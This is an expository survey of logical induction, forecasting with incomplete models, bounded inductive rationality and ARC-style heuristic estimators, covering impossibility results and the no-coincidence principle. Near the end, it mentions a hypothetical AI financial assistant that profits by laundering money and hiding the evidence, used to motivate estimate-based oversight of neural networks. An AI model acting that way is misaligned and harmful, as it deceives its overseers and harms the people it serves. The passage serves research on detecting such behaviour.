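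No polynomial-time program can compute the prices of any logical inductor over a theory such as Peano arithmetic (PA). Suppose one could, and consider the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". A trader could compute the price before placing an order. If it is below 50 cents, the sentence is true, and the trader buys a share. Otherwise the sentence is false, and the trader sells a share for at least 50 cents. Either way, the trader gains at least 50 cents once the deductive process, the program that supplies the market with theorems, has settled the sentence. By waiting for each bet to settle before making the next, the trader gains without limit and never risks more than 50 cents.

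The polynomial-time limit on traders is arbitrary. *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* proves that if we look at an ordinary logical inductor only on days 2^(2ⁿ), exponential-time traders cannot exploit its prices either. The number of the nth such day is so large that a polynomial in it eventually exceeds any time limit of the form 2^(nᶜ), so a polynomial-time trader could have carried out the same strategy. The stronger guarantee needs no new algorithm, but it covers only days that are very far apart, and the fifth is day 4,294,967,296.

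### No computable rate of convergence

The price of every theorem tends to one dollar, but no program can work out how long this takes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove it from the fact that provability is undecidable. Suppose there were a computable rule f such that the price of any theorem φ stays above 1 − ε after day f(φ, ε). To decide whether PA proves a given sentence φ, a program could run two searches side by side:

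- It looks for a proof of φ.
- It looks for a whole number b and a day n later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is at most 1 − 1/b.

If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds, and f's guarantee prevents the second from succeeding. If φ is not a theorem, its limiting price is below 1, so for some b the price eventually stays below 1 − 1/b, and the second search succeeds. The program would always stop with the right answer, which is impossible, so no such rule f exists.

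The proof applies to every logical inductor, however it is programmed. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that if a polynomial-time program can list a sequence of theorems, a logical inductor learns to give each one a high probability when its turn comes, even if the proof turns up much later. No computable rule can give the time by which this learning is complete for every such sequence, because the rule would also work for any single theorem φ, repeated as the sequence φ, φ, φ and so on.

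We can still say something about the size of the mistakes. The construction gives trader number k, with a budget of b dollars, a weight of 2^(−k−b) in the combined order. That order never gains more than one dollar in total, and the other traders can pull it down by at most two. It follows that

total gain of trader k with budget b ≤ 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars.

For trader number 100 with a budget of one dollar, the limit on gains is about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars. If the trader gains ten cents from each mispriced claim, the bound allows more than 10³¹ of them. Solomonoff's predictor has a far smaller error bound for a computable sequence, but its predictions are not computable. The trader's bound is consistent with the lack of a convergence rate because it limits gains, not the wait for a proof.

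### If someone needs an answer today

The definition of a logical inductor does not constrain prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. A trader that exploits one market can store the price differences in a finite table. It uses the table to trade on the other market as it would have on the first, and makes no trades on the days when the prices differ. Skipping those days changes its total by a bounded amount, so its gains are still unlimited.

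Someone could therefore replace the first trillion days of prices with 99 cents for Goldbach's conjecture and 99 cents for its negation, and the result would still be a logical inductor. Anyone who consulted the market during that period would get nonsense. The published algorithm doesn't do this, but the definition alone gives no reason to trust its early prices. Trusting them would require evidence about the algorithm itself, such as a record of its past forecasts.

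She also cannot tell the algorithm to concentrate on her question. *variations of the garrabrant inductor* suggests running the traders on the chosen sentence first, then on other sentences in proportion to their influence on its price. It does not prove that this would settle the question sooner, and its author was unsure whether the method would work in practice.

### What the prices approach

The limiting prices are coherent. They also give every sentence that the axioms do not refute a probability of at least

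C × 2^(−κ),

where κ is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that prints the sentence, and C is a fixed positive constant. If the market starts without the axioms of PA, it ends up giving a positive probability to all of them being true together, although there are infinitely many. The universal semimeasure gives this probability 0. Otherwise, a program fed with coin tosses would have a positive chance of printing a complete consistent extension of PA, which Garrabrant and colleagues note is impossible.

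A program can compute each day's prices exactly, but they are incoherent because only finitely many sentences have a price above zero on any day, which leaves infinitely many theorems with a price of zero. The limit is coherent, so it is not computable, only limit-computable. This gives a quick proof that no computable rate of convergence covers all sentences, since a program could use such a rate to compute the limit. The proof above is stronger because it rules out a computable rate even for theorems alone.

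*what are universal inductors again* describes a variant in which, every day and not just in the limit, the prices form a probability distribution over ways of marking all the sentences true or false. The prices are therefore consistent with "and", "or" and "not" from the start, but there still can't be a day when every theorem has probability 1.

*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, by a researcher who writes as Diffractor, showed that a market whose prices never change cannot be a logical inductor, even if it offers the limiting prices from the first day. The argument uses a family of unprovable sentences arranged in levels, like the possible beginnings of an unknown string of bits. Level m has 2ᵐ sentences, exactly one of which is true. Their prices must add up to a dollar, or a trader could make a sure profit, so at least one of them costs no more than 2⁻ᵐ dollars.

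A trader with one dollar goes through all these sentences in turn. Each day it sells yesterday's shares for what it paid and spends the dollar on the next sentence. It can never lose more than that dollar, but when it reaches the cheapest sentence on level 20, it gets more than a million shares, which would be worth over a million dollars if that sentence were true. Its possible gains have no limit, and the definition forbids this. In an actual logical inductor the prices keep moving, so the trader might not get its dollar back.

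Diffractor took this as a sign that the definition is too strict. The market loses without limit only if the unknown string follows a path on which the price keeps halving, and no program can list such a path. One suggested remedy was to ignore gains that arise only in a set of worlds with probability zero. Another was to require the trader's wealth to grow toward infinity and stay high, because this trader has lost its dollar on most days and is rich only occasionally.

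A commenter corrected the post's example, which used statements about the consistency of PA. Some of these statements imply others, so not every combination of truth values is possible, but a tree of self-referential sentences avoids the problem. The commenter also sketched an argument that the second remedy fails. For each n, a trader can choose n sentences so that a claim that they are all true costs at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, then spend 2⁻ⁿ dollars on that claim. The trader spends at most a dollar in total and holds at least one share of each claim. If all the sentences are true, its wealth grows without limit and never falls back.

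Nobody can compute the limiting prices, so the result has little practical effect. But it shows that meeting the definition depends on how the prices move as well as where they end up.

### Fewer traders and simpler questions

The obvious way to reduce the computation is to admit fewer traders. Garrabrant and colleagues observe that their construction also works with linear-time traders, although the resulting market loses some of the guarantees. They also suggested taking a narrow subject and a small collection of fast traders, and finding approximate prices with standard numerical methods. In 2016 they called it an untested empirical question whether this would learn logical patterns in practice. Faster traders reduce only the first of the three computational demands. If the traders bet on 100 basic sentences, there may still be 10³⁰ markings to check.

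The other two demands on computing time almost disappear if the market handles one yes-or-no question at a time and learns the answer before the next. There are then only two markings and one price. If the traders' combined order is to buy at a low price and sell at a high one, and the order changes continuously with the price, then it is zero at some price in between. A program can find that price by repeatedly halving the interval, and 20 halvings locate it to within one millionth of a dollar. The program sets the price at one dollar if the traders want to buy at every price, and at zero if they want to sell at every price.

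This is the setting of *online learning*, in which a program makes a forecast, sees the outcome and moves on. Forecasting one bit at a time in this way is called *defensive forecasting*. The method needs little computation because it leaves out what made logical induction difficult. It cannot maintain a probability for Goldbach's conjecture over many years, or use the logical relations among a thousand open claims.

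### Forecasting with incomplete models

Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, adapted the market to sequences of observations. An *incomplete model* is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. It specifies some features of the sequence and leaves the rest open. For example, in one such model every second bit copies the bit before it, and the other bits can follow any distribution. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) explains that for a single bit, the set amounts to an interval, such as "the probability of a 1 is between 0.6 and 0.8".

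Kosoy's theorem covers any countable list of incomplete models. It guarantees a forecaster whose forecasts almost surely converge to any model on the list that contains the true source of the observations. To see why, suppose a model correctly puts the probability that the next observation is 1 between 0.6 and 0.8, but the forecast is 0.5. A gambler who pays 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the observation is 1 gains at least ten cents on average. The forecaster can't keep making such forecasts, because it sets its prices so that no gambler on its list can gain without limit.

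Online learning already covers models that predict the next bit only at certain times, under the name *sleeping experts*. Kosoy's version also covers models that never give an exact probability. For example, a model of a noisy sensor with three possible readings might specify only that each reading has a probability of at least 0.1.

The theorem gives no running time, because Kosoy deliberately leaves computational complexity aside, noting only that a forecaster always takes more computation than the models it learns. The convergence is also weaker than in ordinary Bayesian learning, because the user has to choose in advance how far ahead the forecasts should be reliable, whereas Bayesian forecasts eventually become reliable arbitrarily far ahead. The forecaster predicts observations, so it has no built-in way to use a proof that one claim implies another.

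*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) identifies a case in which a program can learn incomplete models efficiently. In its setting, a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees an outcome. The true model restricts the average outcome of each action, and an adversary picks any distribution the model allows. The learner's *regret* is the total reward that the best action guarantees under the true model, minus the total reward the learner receives. If the restrictions are linear equations, the rewards are linear, and the actions and outcomes satisfy some geometric conditions, a polynomial-time learner can keep its regret after T rounds to about √T, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the problem. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000, an average of 0.001 units of reward per round.

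Several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can solve them unless P equals NP. Computing with incomplete models is not efficient in general, and the efficient case uses a much more limited language than that of arithmetic.

Kosoy and Pathak require regret to grow no faster than T raised to some fixed power below 1, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the problem. They explain that success in the limit is too weak a requirement, because an exponential-time learner can meet it in polynomial time by waiting. The learner puts off a computation of 2ᵏ steps until it has about 2ᵏ observations, when the computation is polynomial in the amount of data. Its average regret still tends to zero, but far too late to be useful.

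### Making decisions instead of quoting prices

A reasoner may not need a probability for every sentence if she only wants to choose well. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, consider an agent who faces one decision after another and receives a reward between 0 and 1 each time. With each choice the agent also estimates its reward. A *hypothesis* is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward, and the agent must meet two conditions:

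- In the long run, the average of its estimates must not exceed the average of its rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. The rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Their main example is a choice between a known sum x and a ticket that pays the value, 0 or 1, of a remote binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the known sum and promises x. The known sum always pays x, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the ticket and promises 0.49. If nobody can predict the digits in the time available, testing this hypothesis pays 0.5 on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting it either. The same holds for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. In the limit, the agent must therefore estimate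 at least the larger of x and 0.5, and the first condition forces it to earn that much. To do so, it has to take the ticket when x is below 0.5 and the known sum when x is above 0.5, with exceptions that become negligibly rare.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that if some option always guarantees a given reward, the agent learns to earn at least that much on average. It also learns to value random and pseudorandom lotteries at their average payoff. The theory also covers rewards that depend on the agent's own reasoning. Suppose one option pays ½ and the other pays 1 only if the agent's program does not choose it. A logically omniscient agent would know its choice in advance and then prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. An agent that meets the two conditions learns to take the ½.

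The conditions depend on which hypotheses the agent considers. Oesterheld and colleagues usually consider hypotheses that a program can compute within a constant multiple of g(t) steps at decision t, for some chosen function g. They show that an agent with limited computing power can meet the conditions. The agent compares promises with rewards, so it doesn't need to list truth assignments or search for market prices, but it still has to consider more and more hypotheses over time.

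In exchange, the agent assigns no probabilities to open conjectures. It learns only from the rewards that arrive after each decision, and it ignores how a choice affects later decisions. Its estimates also may not be sensible at first. Oesterheld and colleagues state that no theory can give the right odds for a bet on Goldbach's conjecture today, or the best use of ten hours on a particular computer.

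### Bets that nothing may ever settle

Timely rewards don't help with claims such as the twin prime conjecture, which no finite calculation can confirm or refute. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, object that logical induction treats such claims indirectly. Its market adjusts prices according to what a particular set of axioms proves, so it gives no reason to trust those axioms. It also has no rule connecting the price of "some x has F" with the prices of F(0), F(1) and so on.

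They first consider a ticket whose value on day t depends on whether the claim holds for the numbers up to t. This gives the wrong value for "some x is at least as large as every y", which is false but holds within every finite range, because the range has a largest number. They prove that no computable payout can tend to 1 for every true sentence and 0 for every false one once the sentences have four alternating quantifiers. Two quantifiers are enough for this result, because such a payout would provide guesses that eventually settle on the right answer for every sentence of the form "for every x there is a y", which we have seen is impossible.

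Their solution turns the ticket into a game. The holder of a ticket on "some x has F" may name any finite set of numbers and exchange the ticket for one on "at least one of these numbers has F". If the ticket is on "every x has F", an opponent names the finite set, and the holder receives a ticket on "all of these numbers have F". The exchanges continue until no quantifiers are left. A calculation then determines whether the ticket pays a dollar. With the false claim above, the holder might name the numbers up to 1,000. The opponent then names 1,001, and the ticket is worthless. With the twin prime conjecture, the opponent names a number, perhaps 10¹⁰⁰, and the holder has to find a larger pair of twin primes.

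The traders and players are again polynomial-time programs, but the prices are easier to find than in logical induction. Each trader's order for a sentence depends only on that sentence's price and never grows as the price rises, so the market can balance supply and demand one sentence at a time. It checks only that traders can pay for what they buy and own what they sell, without going through truth assignments. But traders can't place an order that depends on the prices of both a claim and its negation, and any agreement between those prices has to come from trading. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call their construction very theoretical and suggest that practical versions use an ordinary double auction, in which buyers and sellers post offers.

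The price measures what the ticket is worth to someone who has to play the game, which may differ from the probability that the claim is true. A trader who is certain that some x has F but can't name a finite set containing such an x may pay very little for the ticket. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that traders therefore have no incentive to bid the price up to their own probability for the claim. They connect this with mathematical constructivism, the view that proving something exists requires showing how to find it.

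## Estimates from heuristic arguments, from 2022

A logical inductor would come to trust the usual argument for the twin prime conjecture only after similar arguments had correctly predicted many other results, whereas number theorists find it convincing at once. They treat two facts about a number as independent, and multiply their probabilities, until they find a reason to think the facts are connected. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask whether a program could reason like this about any mathematical quantity. The rule is old, and Terence Tao stated it in much the same form in 2012.

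### Counting twin primes

By the prime number theorem, a number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability about 1/(ln x)². Summing this over all x below one million gives about 6,247 twin prime pairs. The simpler formula N/(ln N)² gives only 5,239, because it treats every number below a million as if it were close to a million, where primes are rarer. The true count is 8,169, so the estimate of 6,247 is 24% too low.

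The two facts are in fact connected. If x is a prime above 2, then x is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. The other small primes matter as well. For any prime p, two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of p with probability (1 − 1/p)². For x and x + 2, the probability is 1/2 if p is 2, since both are odd or both are even. If p is larger, it is 1 − 2/p, because x has to avoid two of the p possible remainders. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the correction for p:

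| Divisors taken into account | Combined correction | Estimated pairs below one million |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 6,247 |
| 2 | 2 | 12,494 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.5 | 9,370 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 1.406 | 8,785 |
| 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 1.367 | 8,541 |
| all primes | 1.320 | 8,248 |

The last estimate is 79 pairs too high, an error of about 1%. If chance had decided each pair independently, we would expect an error of around √8,248, or 91. Taking only the divisor 2 into account, as in the second row, more than doubles the error, so a valid argument can make an estimate worse.

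The estimated number of pairs grows without limit as we look at larger numbers. If we also treat different pairs as independent, there are infinitely many twin primes with probability 1. But nobody has proved the conjecture, and this probability covers only the uncertainty due to chance, not the possibility that we have overlooked a connection. The naive rule also gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many primes x for which x + 1 is prime, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair, since one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Correcting for the divisor 2 fixes this mistake, because x and x + 1 are never both odd, so the estimate is multiplied by 0.

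### When the connection is harder to see

Fermat's last theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is above 2. To estimate the number of solutions, fix a and let b run from 1 to a. The sum then lies above aⁿ and no higher than 2aⁿ. Of the aⁿ numbers in that range, a have the form aⁿ + bⁿ, and about (2^(1/n) − 1)a are nth powers. If the two properties are independent, the expected number of solutions for this a is about

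(2^(1/n) − 1)/a^(n−2).

For n = 4 and above, the sum of these terms over all a is finite and small. For n = 3, the terms are about 0.26/a, so their sum grows without limit, though very slowly. The rule therefore predicts infinitely many solutions for cubes, about three of them among numbers up to a million, but there are none. Christiano and colleagues point out that having no solutions up to a million had a probability of about 5% under the rule, which is suspicious but not decisive.

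The missing connection is an algebraic identity that turns any solution for cubes into a larger one. Closer analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. The probability of a solution then drops from 1 to 0. This argument is much easier than proving Fermat's last theorem for every n, but it is far from obvious.

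Such large reversals are unusual. For fourth powers, the estimated probability of a solution starts at 2.8% and moves to 2.3%, 1.4%, 1.7% and 2.2% as Christiano and colleagues add considerations one at a time. Checking a modest number of small cases then reduces it to about 0.01%. The rule also predicts that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that it has none, but Noam Elkies disproved this in 1988. In the smallest solution, d is 422,481.

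Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, since they had no formal standard for rejecting bad arguments. Researchers have also applied the method outside number theory, using a random walk to forecast that a six-state Turing machine called Antihydra never halts.

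### From proof checkers to heuristic estimators

Because proof has a formal definition, a program can check a proof without understanding the subject. Christiano and colleagues want a program that does the same for heuristic arguments, which lack such a definition. A *heuristic estimator* G takes a formal expression for a quantity X and a set Π of arguments in some formal language, and efficiently computes a best guess of X, written G(X | Π). It doesn't look for arguments itself. A proof checker establishes nothing about a claim until it receives a valid proof, but an estimator always outputs a number, even if Π is empty. It also has to accept several arguments at once, because a later one may undermine an earlier one.

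They propose six conditions:

1. If c is a constant, G(c | Π) = c.
2. For any constants a and b, G(aX + bY | Π) = a·G(X | Π) + b·G(Y | Π). They call this *linearity*.
3. Anyone who has a proof that X ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of X from falling below 0, whatever other arguments Π contains. They call this *respect for proofs*.
4. Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
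5. Adding an argument that is irrelevant to X does not change the estimate of X.
6. If nothing in Π suggests that X and Y are related, G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π)·G(Y | Π).

The last two are informal, because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "related" precisely enough. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all six.

Even linearity rules out some natural ideas. Suppose an estimator outputs the midpoint between the best lower and upper bounds anyone has proved. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. The estimator then gives ½ for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These four quantities add up to 1, so linearity requires their estimates to add up to 1 as well, but they add up to 2.

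The conditions also don't guarantee that an estimator accepts the right arguments. Christiano and colleagues therefore proposed testing it on cases like the twin primes, where any large revision would astonish experts. In each case, some formal version of the accepted argument should keep the estimate close to the accepted value, whatever further arguments anyone adds. A programmer could hard-code the answers to a fixed list of cases, so the researchers planned to keep a private set for testing.

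### A smaller problem: Boolean circuits

Arithmetic as a whole is too ambitious a starting point, so they suggest practising on Boolean circuits. A *Boolean circuit* passes a string of bits through a sequence of gates, such as AND and OR, until the last gate outputs 0 or 1. The task is to estimate the proportion of inputs that make the circuit output 1.

The simplest method assumes that each input bit has a probability of ½ of being 1 and that the inputs to every gate are independent. Christiano and colleagues apply it to a circuit with three input bits whose last gate outputs 1 if exactly one of two earlier gates does. The method gives each of those earlier gates a probability of 3/8 of outputting 1, so its estimate for the whole circuit is 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 47%. The circuit actually outputs 1 on 25% of inputs, because the two earlier gates share an input and tend to have the same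 output.

Trying random inputs gives a good estimate for this circuit and for larger ones. A thousand random inputs usually give the proportion to within a few percentage points, and an overlooked connection can't distort the result. However, sampling is impractical for very small probabilities. Telling a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples, while we may be able to distinguish them quickly by reasoning about the circuit's structure. Similarly, nobody can simulate 10²⁰ colliding gas molecules to see how they spread through a container. If we treat the molecules as independent, we only have to follow the distribution of one molecule's position and velocity, and the work does not depend on the number of molecules.

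Christiano and colleagues care more about another difference, which they admit they can't define precisely. Sampling shows that a circuit usually outputs 1 but not why, and it works just as well on a circuit that someone has scrambled to hide its structure. They want estimates derived by reasoning forward from the definition, as in a proof. Suppose someone computes a single term of a long sum and finds that it is 1 higher than expected. The estimator they want would raise its estimate of the sum by exactly 1. A statistician who finds that 1,000 randomly chosen terms are all 7 will conclude that the rest are probably 7 too. This changes the estimate much more, but the inference depends on how she chose the terms.

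A proof explains why a statement is true, but some true statements may have no proof. If f is a complicated function whose values are 0 or 1, with no apparent pattern or bias, then it is almost certain that, for every N above 100, more than 1% of the values f(1), …, f(N) are 1s. But a proof would have to use some structure in f, and there may be none. Christiano and colleagues suspect that most true statements of this kind are unprovable and that mathematicians rarely notice because they work in areas where proofs are possible.

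### An estimator that makes squares negative

Their best attempt at an estimator works on *arithmetic circuits*, whose gates add or multiply real numbers. It estimates a circuit's average output when the inputs are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

If we ignore all connections and follow only the averages, we get 0 for the average of z², where z is one of the inputs. The true value is 1. To do better, we can also keep track of *covariances*, which measure how far two quantities tend to rise and fall together. For the product of X and Y,

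average of XY = average of X × average of Y + covariance of X and Y.

The factors of (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂) have averages of 0 and 1, so multiplying the averages gives an estimate of 0. Both factors contain z₂, which gives them a covariance of 1, and adding this to the estimate gives the correct answer, 1. The full method, *cumulant propagation*, also tracks connections among three or more quantities that the connections between pairs do not account for. A large circuit has too many of these to track, so an argument here is a list of the ones that matter, and the method sets the rest to 0. Christiano and colleagues found that tracking covariances often gave much better estimates than averages alone on small random circuits and shallow neural networks, but they published no figures.

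The method meets their conditions except respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and that X and Y have a covariance of 0.9, as do Y and Z. If the list leaves out the covariance of X and Z, the method sets it to 0 and calculates

average of (X − 2Y + Z)² = 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2.

The average of a square can't be negative. In this case, a better default for the covariance of X and Z fixes the problem. Both are closely connected to Y, so a sensible default is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an estimate of 0.42. But for connections among larger groups of quantities, Christiano and colleagues knew of no fix that avoids an exponential increase in running time. Replacing every impossible negative estimate with 0 would discard the information behind it, and the simplest version of this method would also violate linearity.

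### Linearity, proofs and an impossibility result

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, returned to Boolean circuits and asked which conditions a program can meet at the same time. In his version, linearity means that if we fix one input bit of a circuit at 0 and then at 1, the estimates for the two resulting circuits must average to the estimate for the original. Respect for proofs now covers any proved linear inequality between the output probabilities of several circuits.

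Neyman found a polynomial-time estimator that satisfies both. It collects all the inequalities proved in Π and adds the equations that must hold between circuits that differ only in which inputs are fixed. It then finds a set of numbers that satisfies all these constraints and extends it to whatever circuit the user asks about. Many sets of numbers may qualify, but the estimator chooses among them arbitrarily. Choosing the centre of the solutions doesn't help much. For three circuits we know nothing about, the centre gives each a probability of ½. If we then add the inequalities that hold between any three circuits and their conjunction, the estimates rise to 14/25, although we have learned nothing about the circuits.

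Neyman's estimator can also output probabilities below 0 or above 1. He proved that, unless P = PP, no polynomial-time estimator can satisfy linearity and respect for proofs while keeping every estimate between 0 and 1. *PP* is a class of problems about whether more than half of all possible inputs pass some easily checked test. It contains NP, so nearly everyone expects it to be larger than P.

The proof uses formulas made of k clauses, such as "x₁ or not-x₂ or x₅", all of which must be true. Neyman treats the placement of "not" as extra input bits, so one large circuit covers every formula with the same variables in the same places.

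1. If we choose all the bits at random, each clause is true with probability 7/8, independently of the others. There is a short proof that the large circuit outputs 1 with probability (7/8)ᵏ.
2. For each clause, there are eight ways to place "not" in it, and for each of these there is one setting of its variables that makes the clause false. A short proof shows that the circuit always outputs 0 in that case. This makes 8k more proofs.
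3. Give the estimator all these proofs. By linearity, its estimates for the individual inputs in one of these cases must average 0. If no estimate may be negative, each must be exactly 0.
4. The remaining inputs are those on which the circuit outputs 1. Their estimates can't exceed 1, but the average over all inputs must be (7/8)ᵏ, which is possible only if each is exactly 1.

The estimator is therefore right about every input. By linearity, its estimate for any formula is the exact proportion of settings that make the formula true. Counting those settings is #P-hard, so if the estimator ran in polynomial time, P would equal PP.

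Neyman also tried a simple estimate for these formulas. It starts from (7/8)ᵏ and adds a correction for each variable, based on where that variable appears with "not". For "(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not-x₁ or x₄ or x₅)", the starting value is 49/64. Either value of x₁ makes one clause true and leaves the other with a probability of 3/4, so the correction for x₁ lowers the estimate to 48/64. The other variables need no correction, and 48/64 is the exact value. On 10,000 random formulas with ten variables and five clauses, the estimates explained 78% of the variation in the true proportions. This is a modest test, since a computer can check all 1,024 settings of ten variables almost instantly.

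### Errors the estimator cannot predict

In ordinary probability, someone who expects to raise her estimate tomorrow should raise it today. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) propose as a further requirement that a heuristic estimator should likewise be unable to predict its own errors.

They illustrate this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no further information, each digit has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate for all twenty is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. When all the digits are in, the sum is 78. Before seeing any of these proofs, the estimator should give 90 not only for the sum but also for the estimate it will output after seeing the first proof. In general, if Π′ is part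 of Π,

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

They call this *iterated estimation*. A second condition, *error orthogonality*, requires that

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

whenever Π₁ and Π₂ are parts of Π. The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y. If this error tended to be positive when the estimate of X was high, adding a small multiple of the X estimate to the Y estimate would improve it.

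Both conditions refer to the estimator's guesses about its own output, which makes them hard to check. They are also easy to satisfy by cheating, since a programmer could make G recognise expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and output whatever the condition requires. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore also consider an objective version. Choose a probability distribution over expressions Y, and a quantity X that might help to predict them. An estimator f is *X-accurate* if

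average of (Y − f(Y)) × X = 0.

If X is always 1, the condition means that the errors average out to zero. It resembles the condition that Kosoy and Appel's optimal estimators satisfy, but here X comes from a short list instead of being any efficient test.

An accurate estimator can be too hard to compute even for a short list of predictors. One of their two test problems is to estimate the average product of several normally distributed quantities that may depend on one another. They proved that computing an accurate linear estimator for a small, simple collection of predictors is #P-hard, and they conjecture that no accurate estimator of any kind is feasible. Approximate accuracy is feasible under certain assumptions about the predictors, but the general case remains open. Their other test problem is to estimate the *permanent* of a square table of numbers. To compute the permanent, we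 take every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products. For this problem, ordinary linear regression on three predictors gives an accurate estimator.

### Coincidences and reasons

Heuristic arguments can replace missing proofs only if there are enough of them. In 2023, the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a *no-coincidence principle*, according to which anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence has a reason for it.

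History offers some support. Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed in 1853 that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1, although nothing seemed to favour either. The explanation came many decades later. Primes and their powers, counted together, split evenly between the two remainders. The square of an odd prime always leaves 1, so the primes themselves must lean towards 3. Christiano and colleagues believe that mathematicians have found such explanations, though often not proofs, for most of the regularities they have studied closely.

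Neyman restates the principle for circuits, saying that if a circuit behaves in a surprising way, some short argument explains it. Every circuit that always outputs 1 should have a short argument that makes this plausible, and most circuits that sometimes output 0 should have no such argument. The argument can be weaker than a proof. If every circuit that always outputs 1 had a short proof of that fact, then "no" answers to NP problems would have short certificates just as "yes" answers do, which most researchers doubt.

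A counterexample would be a circuit that outputs 1 on every input even though nothing in its structure makes this likely. A circuit with 100 input bits has about 10³⁰ possible inputs. If a fair coin decided each output, the chance of getting only 1s would be 2^(−10³⁰). Only about 2^(10⁹) circuits can be described in a billion bits, so we should not expect even one of them to output only 1s by chance. People can build circuits that always output 1, but then the way they built the circuit explains its outputs. If they scramble the circuit afterwards, the original design and the scrambling steps still make up a short explanation, even if nobody else could find it.

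Running all 10³⁰ inputs would prove that the circuit always outputs 1, but Christiano and colleagues would not accept this as a good explanation, because each step of the check would be another unexplained coincidence. It would also be hard to convince anyone that a particular circuit was a counterexample, because a short proof that it always outputs 1 would supply the reason that a counterexample must lack.

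Outside circuits, the most serious candidate they know of is the consistency of strong axiom systems such as ZFC. ZFC has infinitely many proofs, and if each had some independent chance of ending in a contradiction, one almost certainly would. Set theorists argue informally that ZFC is consistent because its axioms describe sets built up in stages from simpler ones. Without a much better idea of how an estimator would work, it is unclear whether it should accept this argument.

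### Why these authors want such estimates

Christiano and his co-authors did this work at or with the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems safe, and they are mainly interested in trained neural networks. Developers learn how a network behaves mostly by running it on examples, a form of sampling. This tells them little about failures too rare to appear in the tests, or about inputs unlike any they have tried. Estimates based on the network's structure might cover both. They might also show whether a network gets a good result for the usual reason. Neyman imagines an AI financial assistant that normally makes money through good trades. If the arguments that explain its usual profits do not account for today's profit, it may have found another method, such as laundering money and hiding the evidence. He describes this plan as more complex and speculative than most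 approaches to overseeing AI.

### Whether a general rule exists

Mathematicians may agree about particular heuristic arguments even if no consistent rule underlies their judgements. One reason to doubt that such a rule exists is that two arguments can give different estimates, which the rule would have to combine. Christiano and colleagues consider a network of points joined by weighted links. They estimate the total weight of all round trips that visit every point once, where a trip's weight is the product of its links' weights. One argument uses the links leaving each point, and another uses the links arriving. If all the weights are positive, they can combine the two arguments by presuming independence again. If the first argument doubles the naive estimate and the second triples it, the combined estimate is six times the naive one.

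However, the combined estimate can be worse than the naive one when the weights are very uneven. The method models links as drawn at random in proportion to their weight, and the same heavy link may come up twice, which makes both conditions fail at once. When Christiano and colleagues correct for this connection between the conditions, the estimate is usually much better than the one either argument gives alone. They take this as a sign that when the rule fails, somebody has missed an argument. A sceptic could answer that a person had to notice the failure and find the repair, and that an estimator without that help would have been wrong.

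A more basic difficulty is that someone can manipulate an estimate by choosing which arguments to reveal. Take the infinite sum of ±1/x^(2/3) over x = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where a complicated rule fixes each sign and the signs look like coin tosses. The total is almost certainly finite and probably within a few units of 0, but the positive terms alone add up to infinity. Someone who reveals only positive terms can therefore push the estimate above any number, and an opponent who reveals only negative terms can bring it back down, much as Demski's manipulator did with true theorems. Having the two sides take turns doesn't always solve the problem. If a third of the signs are replaced by +2 and the rest by −1, each positive term counts for more, and the estimate goes to infinity although the true sum is finite. Knowing that the quantity lies between −1 and 1 doesn't always help either. For some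 such quantities, selected arguments can make the estimate swing between those limits forever, whatever the true value is.

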